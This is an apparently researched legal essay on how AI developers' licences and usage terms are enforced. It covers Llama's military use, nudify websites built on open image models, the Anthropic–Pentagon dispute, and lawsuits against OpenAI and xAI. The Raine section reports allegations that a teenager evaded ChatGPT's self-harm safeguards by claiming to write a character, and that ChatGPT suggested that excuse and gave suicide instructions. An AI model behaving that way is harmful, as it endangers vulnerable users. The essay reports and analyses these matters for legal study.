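Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Clegg (2024) wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that the contractor Scale AI was adapting Llama for tasks such as "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities". NDTV's *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors* describes this as an exception to Meta's ban and reports that Meta extended it to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union, as Kaplan announced in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025).

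Meyer doubts that Meta made the first announcement in response to the Reuters story, because it could hardly have arranged so many partnerships in a few days. But he points out that Meta was now letting American contractors do roughly what the Chinese researchers had done without permission. Meta therefore allows or forbids much the same military work depending on who does it, but it cannot see who is running a downloaded model.

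The exception also suggests that, before November 2024, Meta's ban may well have done more to keep Llama out of the American military than out of the Chinese one. Lockheed Martin could have downloaded Llama as easily as the Academy of Military Science could, but an American contractor has lawyers, a reputation and assets that a court can reach, so it has good reason to get permission first.

### Stable Diffusion and the "nudify" websites

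The licence for Stable Diffusion 2 forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". None of its rules mentions sexual deepfakes, but Henderson and Lemley read terms like these as prohibiting sexual images made without the subject's consent. Many people have used open image models to make such images. They fine-tune a model on pornography until it can take a photograph of a clothed woman, keep her face and replace her body with a naked one. Website operators then let customers upload photographs and charge for the resulting pictures.

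In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such websites. His office found that people had visited them more than 200 million times in the first half of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) lists defendants in the United States, Britain, Estonia, Spain and China. It attributes the websites to adapted "open-source" image models but does not name the models in its account of the technology, so it is unclear how many websites ran on Stable Diffusion.

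Two of the websites also had a rule telling users to get consent from the person in the photograph, but the complaint alleges that the operator, Sol Ecom, accepted any picture and never checked for consent. If so, a user could break both the website's rule and the underlying model's licence, with no technical control to stop them.

Chiu sued on behalf of the people of California under the state's Unfair Competition Law, rather than relying on either rule. He alleged that the websites broke state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography. He did not have to prove that an operator had accepted a licence, that anybody owned the model or that its developer had lost money.

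In the first settlement, in May 2025, Briver, which had run two of the websites, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on operating such services. By then ten websites were offline or blocked in California, partly because some companies that manage web addresses had cooperated, according to *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025). *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, February 2026) reported a second settlement and 11 closed websites, at least in California. Chiu expected to win by default against three more companies, but his office was still trying to deliver the lawsuit to the defendant in China.

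That is a modest result for 18 months of work, though Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had even sued over such images. The models are still available, so a new operator can start from the same files. According to the complaint, earlier releases and pornographic adaptations "continue to circulate online" even when developers add safeguards to new releases.

Closing the websites is still worthwhile, because many of their customers would not know how to fine-tune a model themselves. Unlike a downloaded model, a website also depends on other companies that can cut it off, including those that provide its web address and process its payments. The complaint alleges that Sol Ecom's customers could pay through services such as PayPal and Apple Pay.

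### Whether anyone owns the weights

Stability AI might have struggled to win a lawsuit of its own, because it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. If Meta holds copyright in Llama's weights, nobody may copy or adapt them without its permission, even if they have never read the licence, and that permission does not extend to the Chinese army. Without copyright, people don't need Meta's permission to copy the weights, so Meta can't set conditions for copying them.

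Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers a model's weights, for two reasons. First, American copyright protects only what a human being created. The US Copyright Office generally refuses to register pictures that an AI model generates from a written prompt, because the machine decides how they look. Similarly, engineers choose the training data and method, but an algorithm sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Second, copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output.

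A developer could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people rarely write or read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is mostly translated from a program that a person wrote, while a model's weights are not.

The developer could also claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. But most developers gathered that data from other people's websites and filtered it largely by machine, which leaves little room for the creativity that copyright requires. The claim would also help the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies, because it resembles their theory that models contain copies of their work.

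No court has settled the question. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) also think that weights are less likely than ordinary software to qualify. Developers have a reason not to force a ruling, since a clear defeat for one would weaken all the others' licences.

Even with a valid copyright, a developer can sue for infringement only if the user broke a limit on the license itself. If a judge read the rule against harassment as a separate promise about how to behave, the developer would have to sue for breach of contract instead.

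### Code and contracts

Developers have a better claim to the software that comes with the weights than to the weights themselves, because people wrote the software. Henderson and Lemley accept that copyright probably protects this code. But the code is usually simple, and many other programs can load the same weights, so a user can avoid the licence on Meta's code by running Llama with one of those. If a developer designed its weights to work only with its own software, others could probably write a compatible program, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that copying a software interface for such a purpose can be fair use.

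The developer's strongest argument is that the user agreed to a contract. Meta and Stability AI now make people accept their terms before downloading a model from the official source. Courts enforce these "clickwrap" agreements far more readily than sign-up pages like the one in *Rose*. Copyright law could still preempt a breach-of-contract claim.

A contract of this kind binds only the person who clicked to accept it. Anyone who downloads a re-uploaded copy of the model is in much the same position as the stranger in *ProCD* who finds the disc in the street and isn't bound by its license. The developer's options against someone who uses the model for a forbidden purpose therefore depend on how that person got it.

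| How the user got the model | If copyright protects the weights | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the terms on the official page | Infringement or breach of contract | Breach of contract, unless preemption blocks the claim |
| Downloaded a re-uploaded copy with the licence attached | Infringement | Possibly breach of contract, if using the copy counts as agreement |
| Downloaded a re-uploaded copy with no terms | Infringement | Probably no claim |

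### How terms get lost

Henderson and Lemley write that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, though they do not measure how often. They also found a website where anyone could use Stable Diffusion without seeing any terms. Someone who removed the terms may have broken their agreement with the developer, but they may be hard to identify and have no money.

Users can also overlook licence terms when a model derives from several others. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made some smaller models by training other companies' models on the answers of a larger one. Chae and colleagues note that each of these smaller models is subject both to the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with no limits on use, and to the licence of the model it was built from. If that model was Llama, Meta's ban on military use still formally applies, but someone who sees "MIT" on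 the download page could easily miss it.

Since version 3.1, Llama's licence has required anyone who releases a model built on Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name. This makes such models easier to recognise, so a company that downloads one can hardly claim not to know that Meta's terms might apply.

But knowing the terms may not be enough to bind the company. Verio was bound by Register.com's terms because it kept returning to the website after it knew them. Someone who already has Llama on a laptop takes nothing more from Meta, and could read an emailed copy of the policy, disagree with it and keep using the model.

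### Models with no use restrictions

Many developers don't try to restrict use. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing models, as of 11 January 2026. The figures below come from their counts, and the last two rows are calculated from their totals.

| Terms | Models |
|---|---|
| Permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT | 307 |
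| Custom licence with use restrictions, such as Llama's or an OpenRAIL licence | 89 |
| Google's Gemma, with a separate policy on prohibited uses | 17 |
| Other licences | 12 |
| No explicit licence | 75 |

Only 106 of the 500 models, about one in five, came with an acceptable use policy. Seventy-five had no licence. If copyright protects weights, nobody has clear permission to copy these 75 models. If it doesn't, anyone can copy them and use them for any lawful purpose.

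Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 96 of the 500, are the most prominent models without use restrictions in their licences. Most carry the Apache 2.0 licence and a few the MIT licence. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the licences nor the documentation that comes with the models refers to it. DeepSeek has released some models under its own licence with use restrictions and others under the MIT licence.

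Alibaba would have trouble enforcing its policy against someone who downloaded Qwen under Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues point out that this licence grants broad rights without limiting the purpose, sets out all the conditions for passing the software on, and does not require anyone to accept it. A user could therefore argue that the licence permits what the policy forbids. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not approve licences that exclude particular fields of use, so a developer that wants to ban military work cannot use an approved licence.

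Some developers also set different rules for different models. In 2024 Klyman listed seven open models without an acceptable use policy, including Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok-1. The list also included a music generator from Meta, which had a detailed policy for Llama. Someone who downloaded Grok-1 could use it to write the fraudulent payroll email without breaking its Apache licence, but making the same request to xAI's hosted chatbot would have broken the company's 2025 terms.

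Unrestricted models also weaken the restricted licences. A military contractor that respects Meta's ban but can't get an exception can build its project on Qwen instead.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California has tried to give one kind of licence term the force of law. Its AI Transparency Act requires developers to embed a hidden marker, which it calls a latent disclosure, in AI-generated images, video and audio so that software can identify them as AI-made. California passed the act in 2024 and later postponed its start from January 2026. The first requirements took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

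The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) told developers to require by contract that licensees keep the marker working, since it is of little use if anyone who licenses the model can switch it off. A developer that learned a licensee had disabled the marker had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. According to National Law Review, the penalty for developers is $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. If a licensee kept using the system, the state's Attorney General or a city or county's lawyers could ask a judge to stop it.

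That version of the act lasted about eight weeks. On 30 September 2026 California enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it rewrote the obligations concerning licensees, among others, and extended the act to developers with fewer than a million monthly users. Anyone relying on the 96-hour deadline now has to check whether the new text keeps it.

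Revoking a licence does not delete the model. Suppose a company in Los Angeles downloads an open image model, disables the marker and sells the results to advertisers, and the developer then revokes its licence. Under the original act, the company would be breaking state law if it kept using the model, and a city attorney could take it to court. This would be true whether or not copyright protects the weights, because the duty to stop came from a statute.

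The rule would be much less effective against an anonymous operator abroad who runs a nudify website on a re-uploaded copy. The developer has no duty to revoke a licence until it knows what he has done, and it can't see how he uses the model. If he never accepted a licence, he may not count as a licensee, and there may be nothing to revoke. Even if the developer found him on the first day, he could copy the model to another server in far less than 96 hours.

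Revocation also conflicts with the most common open licence, Apache 2.0, whose terms describe the permission it grants as irrevocable. A developer that wanted to be able to withdraw an image model would need a different licence.

The required term is also much narrower than an acceptable use policy, since it protects the marker and forbids no harmful use. A nudify website that left the marker in place would satisfy this part of the act, but a sexual deepfake with a hidden marker can still humiliate the person it shows. These rules don't cover text, so they would not have affected ChatBIT or the payroll email.

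Websites that distribute models may be a better target for enforcement than the people who download them. California amended the act in 2025 to give these websites their own duties, which take effect later, according to LexBlog. By removing a model, Hugging Face can stop thousands of people from downloading it there without knowing who they are. People who already have the model could still post it elsewhere, as they did when Meta tried to remove the unofficial copies of Llama.

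## Anthropic and the Pentagon: usage limits for a powerful customer

Unlike Meta with Llama, Anthropic knew who its military customers were, and they had agreed to its terms. But Anthropic could not see what they did with Claude, and they were powerful enough to demand new terms. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two limits on its use, and within a week the government had designated the company a risk to national security.

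### The contract and its two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

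Military users had their own version of the usage policy. By January 2026 it let them analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection.

Every version for the Pentagon kept two prohibitions, on "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare" (roughly, weapons that choose and attack targets without a person making the decision). Officials did not treat these limits as a security problem at first. While both were in force, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

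### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

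Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency may be able to buy location records from a data broker without a warrant. A few analysts could use those records to follow only a handful of people, while an AI model could compile a profile of everyone in a city.

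Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

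Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also the Pentagon's negotiator. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

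Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. They also told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Under a general licence, contractors could even use it to write software for a military system.

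### Two lawsuits with opposite results

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The one in California challenged the designation made under a defence procurement law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. The other, in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), challenged a parallel designation made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

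Judge Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The procurement law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system, and in her view openly insisting on a contract term does not make a company a saboteur.

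She was also unimpressed by the Pentagon's evidence. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no such access, and the government did not rebut it. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other model whose inner workings are opaque, so their only remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company.

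The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. On 8 April it declined to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against interference with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation 2–1, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk the act covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

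The results could differ partly because the 2018 act is worded more broadly. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or manipulate a system. The two courts also disagreed about what had provoked the government, which Judge Lin thought was Anthropic's speech. The headline of a legal analysis in Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), gives the contrary view, that the cause was Anthropic's refusal of contract terms.

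The majority's reasoning may also apply to other AI companies. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks apply to every large AI model, including those the Pentagon bought instead.

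On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed the other way. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November, when the court had apparently not yet decided, that it would probably rehear the case.

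At the beginning of December, Anthropic had won against the government-wide ban and one designation but was still subject to the other. That is why Michael could insist, after Judge Lin ruled against the government, that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for its offices to remove Claude passed in early September. Neither court ordered the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's limits.

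### What Anthropic could see

Judge Lin described the limits for military users as "purely contractual". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Once it had supplied a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

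How much a supplier sees depends mainly on who runs the computers.

| Where the model runs | What the supplier can normally see |
|---|---|
| The supplier's own servers | Prompts, replies and account details |
| The supplier's servers, through another company's product | Prompts and replies, but often not who the end user is |
| A classified system run by the customer or a contractor | Only what the customer or contractor chooses to report |

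When its model runs on a classified system, Anthropic knows little more about each use than Meta does about each use of a downloaded copy of Llama. But Anthropic knows who the customer is, and it can end the contract or refuse to supply the next model.

The war on Iran showed how little a supplier may know about how its model is used. The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, while the military was still allowed to use Claude. Newsweek reported that Maven, an AI targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November,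 and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one, according to The Next Web. His lack of knowledge is consistent with the undisputed evidence in the California case. If an analyst used Claude through Maven to prepare a list of targets, the request went through Palantir's software to a copy of Claude on a system that Anthropic could not inspect. Any records would be with the Pentagon and perhaps Palantir.

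Even with full records, Anthropic might not have found a breach of its policy, because neither limit forbids using Claude to help choose a target that turns out to be a school. If an officer approved the strike, it was not autonomous warfare in the ordinary sense, even if the intelligence was bad.

The pace of the strikes makes this less clear. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. Many officers may have shared the work and spent hours on each target, or a few may have approved whatever the software suggested. In the second case, a person would formally have made each decision, but the limit would have achieved very little. To tell which happened, a supplier would need to know how long each officer spent on each target and how often they rejected one.

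Without such records, a supplier can ask its partners, but asking may also be risky. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software contractor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Michael still listed the question among his reasons for calling the company a risk.

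Before handing over a model, a supplier can also train it to refuse certain requests, and the refusals work wherever the model runs. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix this. Claude could also refuse an order to fire a missile autonomously. But, as with the payroll email, a request to match two lists of phone numbers may look the same whether the numbers belong to foreign spies or American protesters.

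### The terms OpenAI and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It published parts of the contract and, a few days later, added a stronger clause on surveillance.

| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's terms, as it described them in February and March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
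| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
| Other uses | Those the military usage policy allowed | All lawful purposes |
| Safeguards | Training before delivery, and a monitor that Anthropic could not read | Cloud access only, with OpenAI's own filters and security-cleared staff involved |

The main difference on weapons is who decides what the limit means. Anthropic's limit was a flat prohibition, whereas OpenAI's applies only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. In response to criticism on this point, OpenAI said that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit by changing them later. Even so, Pentagon lawyers would normally be the first to interpret those rules, and perhaps the only ones if the use is secret.

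The word "intentional" leaves a similar gap in the surveillance clause. An agency that collects data about foreigners may pick up a great deal about Americans without intending to. Amodei had warned in his emails to Michael that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

As described, OpenAI's safeguards look stronger than any Anthropic had. If OpenAI runs its own filters, it may be able to block some forbidden requests, and employees with security clearance could notice a use that a filter misses. In a memo to his staff, which The Information published, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day his own company lost the customer, but the list of phone numbers would be as hard for OpenAI's filter to judge as for Claude. No outsider has been able to test how well the safeguards work on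 classified systems.

OpenAI's arrangement also seems inconsistent with the case against Anthropic. In his memo, Michael warned that a supplier could interfere with its model during an operation. A supplier that runs live filters in the cloud has more power to interfere than one that hands over a finished model.

xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work in the same month, according to press reports, and announced no comparable limits of its own. Hegseth's claim that he had other vendors to choose from was therefore true.

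### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His rhetoric reflects a serious argument about democracy. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace the head of a private company. If every supplier added its own moral rules, officers would have to know which company's model was inside each system before they could use it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a more practical version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says that a vendor creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of a model the military depends on.

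Anthropic's negotiating position gave this worry some basis. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If he is right, a commander might have had to wait for a company's permission during an attack. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in operational decisions.

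The Pentagon also said the limits were unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If that was true, a written ban would have restricted the Pentagon little. It objected mainly to letting a supplier write the ban and decide when it applied, and that objection holds even if officials never wanted to do either.

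Anthropic's argument starts from the fact that no company has to sell to the military. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic's refusal stopped the military from using Claude but, unlike a veto, did not stop it from acting. The refusal would have been closer to a veto if no other model had been good enough, or if every supplier had adopted the same limits.

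The case for refusing is also stronger for the limit on autonomous weapons than for the limit on surveillance. The weapons limit resembles a manufacturer's warning that a helicopter is unsafe above a certain altitude. Anthropic knows how Claude fails, and it could lift the limit once the model became reliable enough. The surveillance limit is mostly a judgement about what the law ought to forbid, and Anthropic has no special authority on that. But a company can decide what it will take part in without such authority, which it would need only if it claimed to decide for everyone else.

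Both positions are compatible with Anthropic keeping its limits and the Pentagon buying from someone else. Judge Lin and Thayer both accept that much, but they disagree about how much further the government may go.

### When the customer can rewrite the rules

Rose could only accept or reject xAI's terms, but the Pentagon could negotiate with Anthropic, which dropped most of its restrictions as a result. Meta similarly exempted the United States and its allies from its ban on military use. A usage policy is therefore least informative about the limits on customers who could do the most damage with a model.

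Anthropic kept its two remaining limits because it was willing to lose the Pentagon as a customer. A start-up that depended on one government contract would probably have given them up, and trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared the same treatment. Anthropic was in a stronger position because the government still wanted its technology. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials were discussing ways to work with the company on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

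It is unclear whether the limits prevented any misuse. There is no public evidence that the military tried to use Claude for either forbidden purpose, and Anthropic could not have seen an attempt. The limits may still have influenced officials, because a department with lawyers and contracting officers is more likely to follow a written term than a phisher is. Michael spent three months negotiating over the two clauses, which suggests he expected at least some people to follow them.

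Now that the Pentagon has other suppliers, Anthropic's refusal affects only what the Pentagon does with Claude. An officer who wants to search Americans' records can use another company's model, subject to that company's terms and the law. The dispute may have had more effect through publicity, since OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause within days, while people were comparing the two companies' terms.

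Congress could go further and forbid both uses by law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. It could also have an inspector with security clearance check the records that Anthropic cannot see.

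## Raine v. OpenAI: usage terms as a company's defence

A developer can use its terms to try to restrain a customer, as Anthropic did, or cite them after someone has come to harm as a reason it should not be held liable. OpenAI cited its terms this way in November 2025, in its answer to a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide.

### The parents' claims and OpenAI's answer

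Adam Raine began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died in April 2025. In August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life and gave him instructions. Their main claims come from product liability law, under which a company can owe damages for a dangerously designed product even if it took reasonable care. The law firm Tyson & Mendes thinks the case may be the first to test whether a chatbot counts as a product under this law. The parents also accuse OpenAI of negligence.

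Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI could see of Adam's conversations. It alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but never ended the conversations. In October 2025 the parents also alleged that OpenAI had deliberately weakened ChatGPT's self-harm safeguards before Adam died.

OpenAI denies that it caused Adam Raine's death. To the extent that anything did, the company blames his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted in Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (2025). According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company pointed to terms that require users under 18 to have the consent of a parent or guardian, and that forbid anyone to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or to bypass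 its safety measures. OpenAI also cited a clause limiting its liability, in which users accept that they use ChatGPT at their own risk.

Two other parts of the defence do not depend on the terms. OpenAI says ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. It also invokes Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. That law fits this case poorly because ChatGPT wrote the replies itself.

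The parents accept that ChatGPT repeatedly gave their son Adam a suicide hotline number. They say he easily got past these messages by giving reasons for his questions that seemed harmless, such as saying he was inventing a character. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT itself suggested this sort of excuse. If so, OpenAI is blaming Adam for breaking a rule that its own product showed him how to break. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam had used ChatGPT just as OpenAI had programmed it to work.

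The case is still at an early stage. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', to be coordinated so that they could share pre-trial work, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By late July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. At the start of December no judge appeared to have ruled on whether OpenAI can rely on its terms. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who are still finding out whether the company can be held legally responsible.

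### How the age rule weakens the contract

OpenAI's terms cap what it owes a user at $100 or what he paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. If that cap applied to Adam's death, the lawsuit would be worth almost nothing even if his parents won. (Whether the terms bound him at all also depends on how OpenAI presented them, as it did in *Rose*.)

Adam's age could let his parents avoid the cap. In California a minor can usually cancel a contract, and his heirs can do so if he dies. The more clearly OpenAI shows that Adam was under 18 and had no permission, the easier it is for his parents to reject the agreement that contains the cap. Some federal judges have held teenagers to website terms, reasoning that they cannot keep the benefits of a service while rejecting its conditions. But the best-known of those rulings only decided which court should hear a case.

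The parents would be in a weaker position if their son had been an adult, because an adult's valid waiver of negligence claims can bind his family after his death. But California does not let a company excuse itself in advance from liability for deliberate wrongdoing, and the state's supreme court confirmed in 2025 that a company cannot cap damages for such wrongdoing either. The allegation that OpenAI weakened its safeguards on purpose could therefore be important in the cases about adults.

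### xAI v. St. Clair

xAI has gone further than OpenAI by suing someone who complained. Its Texas suit against Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, followed the one she had filed in New York in January 2026 over sexualised Grok images of herself. xAI argues that her suit broke the forum clause in its terms, which fixes where disputes must go.

The latest known ruling came in June, when the New York judge sent St. Clair's own case to Texas. On 10 August xAI asked the Texas court to let its separate suit against her proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. The court appears not to have ruled on that request by early December.

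The June order already gave xAI a hearing in the court of its choice, which is the purpose of a forum clause. xAI could still recover money through the second suit, most plausibly its legal fees in New York. The suit could also discourage other people from suing xAI over fake nude pictures, since xAI may sue them in return.

St. Clair conceded that she had seen the terms. But somebody could have made the same kind of pictures of a woman who had never used X or Grok, and she could not have agreed to the terms. How far a company's terms protect it therefore depends on who is suing.

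| Who sues the company | Has that person accepted the terms? | What the terms can do |
|---|---|---|
| An adult user | Usually, if the notice was clear | Limit the claim and decide where the user brings it |
| The parents of a child who used the service | Not for themselves, and they may be able to cancel the child's agreement | Probably little |
| A person shown in another user's picture | Only if she has an account of her own | Decide where she sues, if she has one |
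| A state attorney general | No | Almost nothing |

Attorneys general are already using that freedom. On 14 October 2026, eight of them announced lawsuits against OpenAI, and many of their claims resemble ones that Meta had recently settled (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Relatives of people killed by ChatGPT users are in a similar position. In April, a federal judge in California allowed a suit to continue over a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). The son could not give up his mother's rights by agreeing to terms when he opened his account.

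### The terms of 86 AI tools

Clauses like OpenAI's and xAI's are standard in the industry. Newman and Sawicki had research assistants collect the terms of 86 generative AI tools between January and May 2025, and at least two people coded each tool's terms. Most of the tools had an indemnity clause, which requires the user to cover the provider's losses, including what the provider pays to people who sue it.

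| Clause | Tools, out of 86 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The user indemnifies the provider | 75 | 87% |
| No claims for negligence | 73 | 85% |
| A cap on damages | 72 | 84% |
| The provider chooses the place | 70 | 81% |
| Arbitration | 47 | 55% |
| No class actions | 44 | 51% |

(A footnote in their introduction gives lower figures for the last two, 51 and 47 per cent, but these do not match their own tables.)

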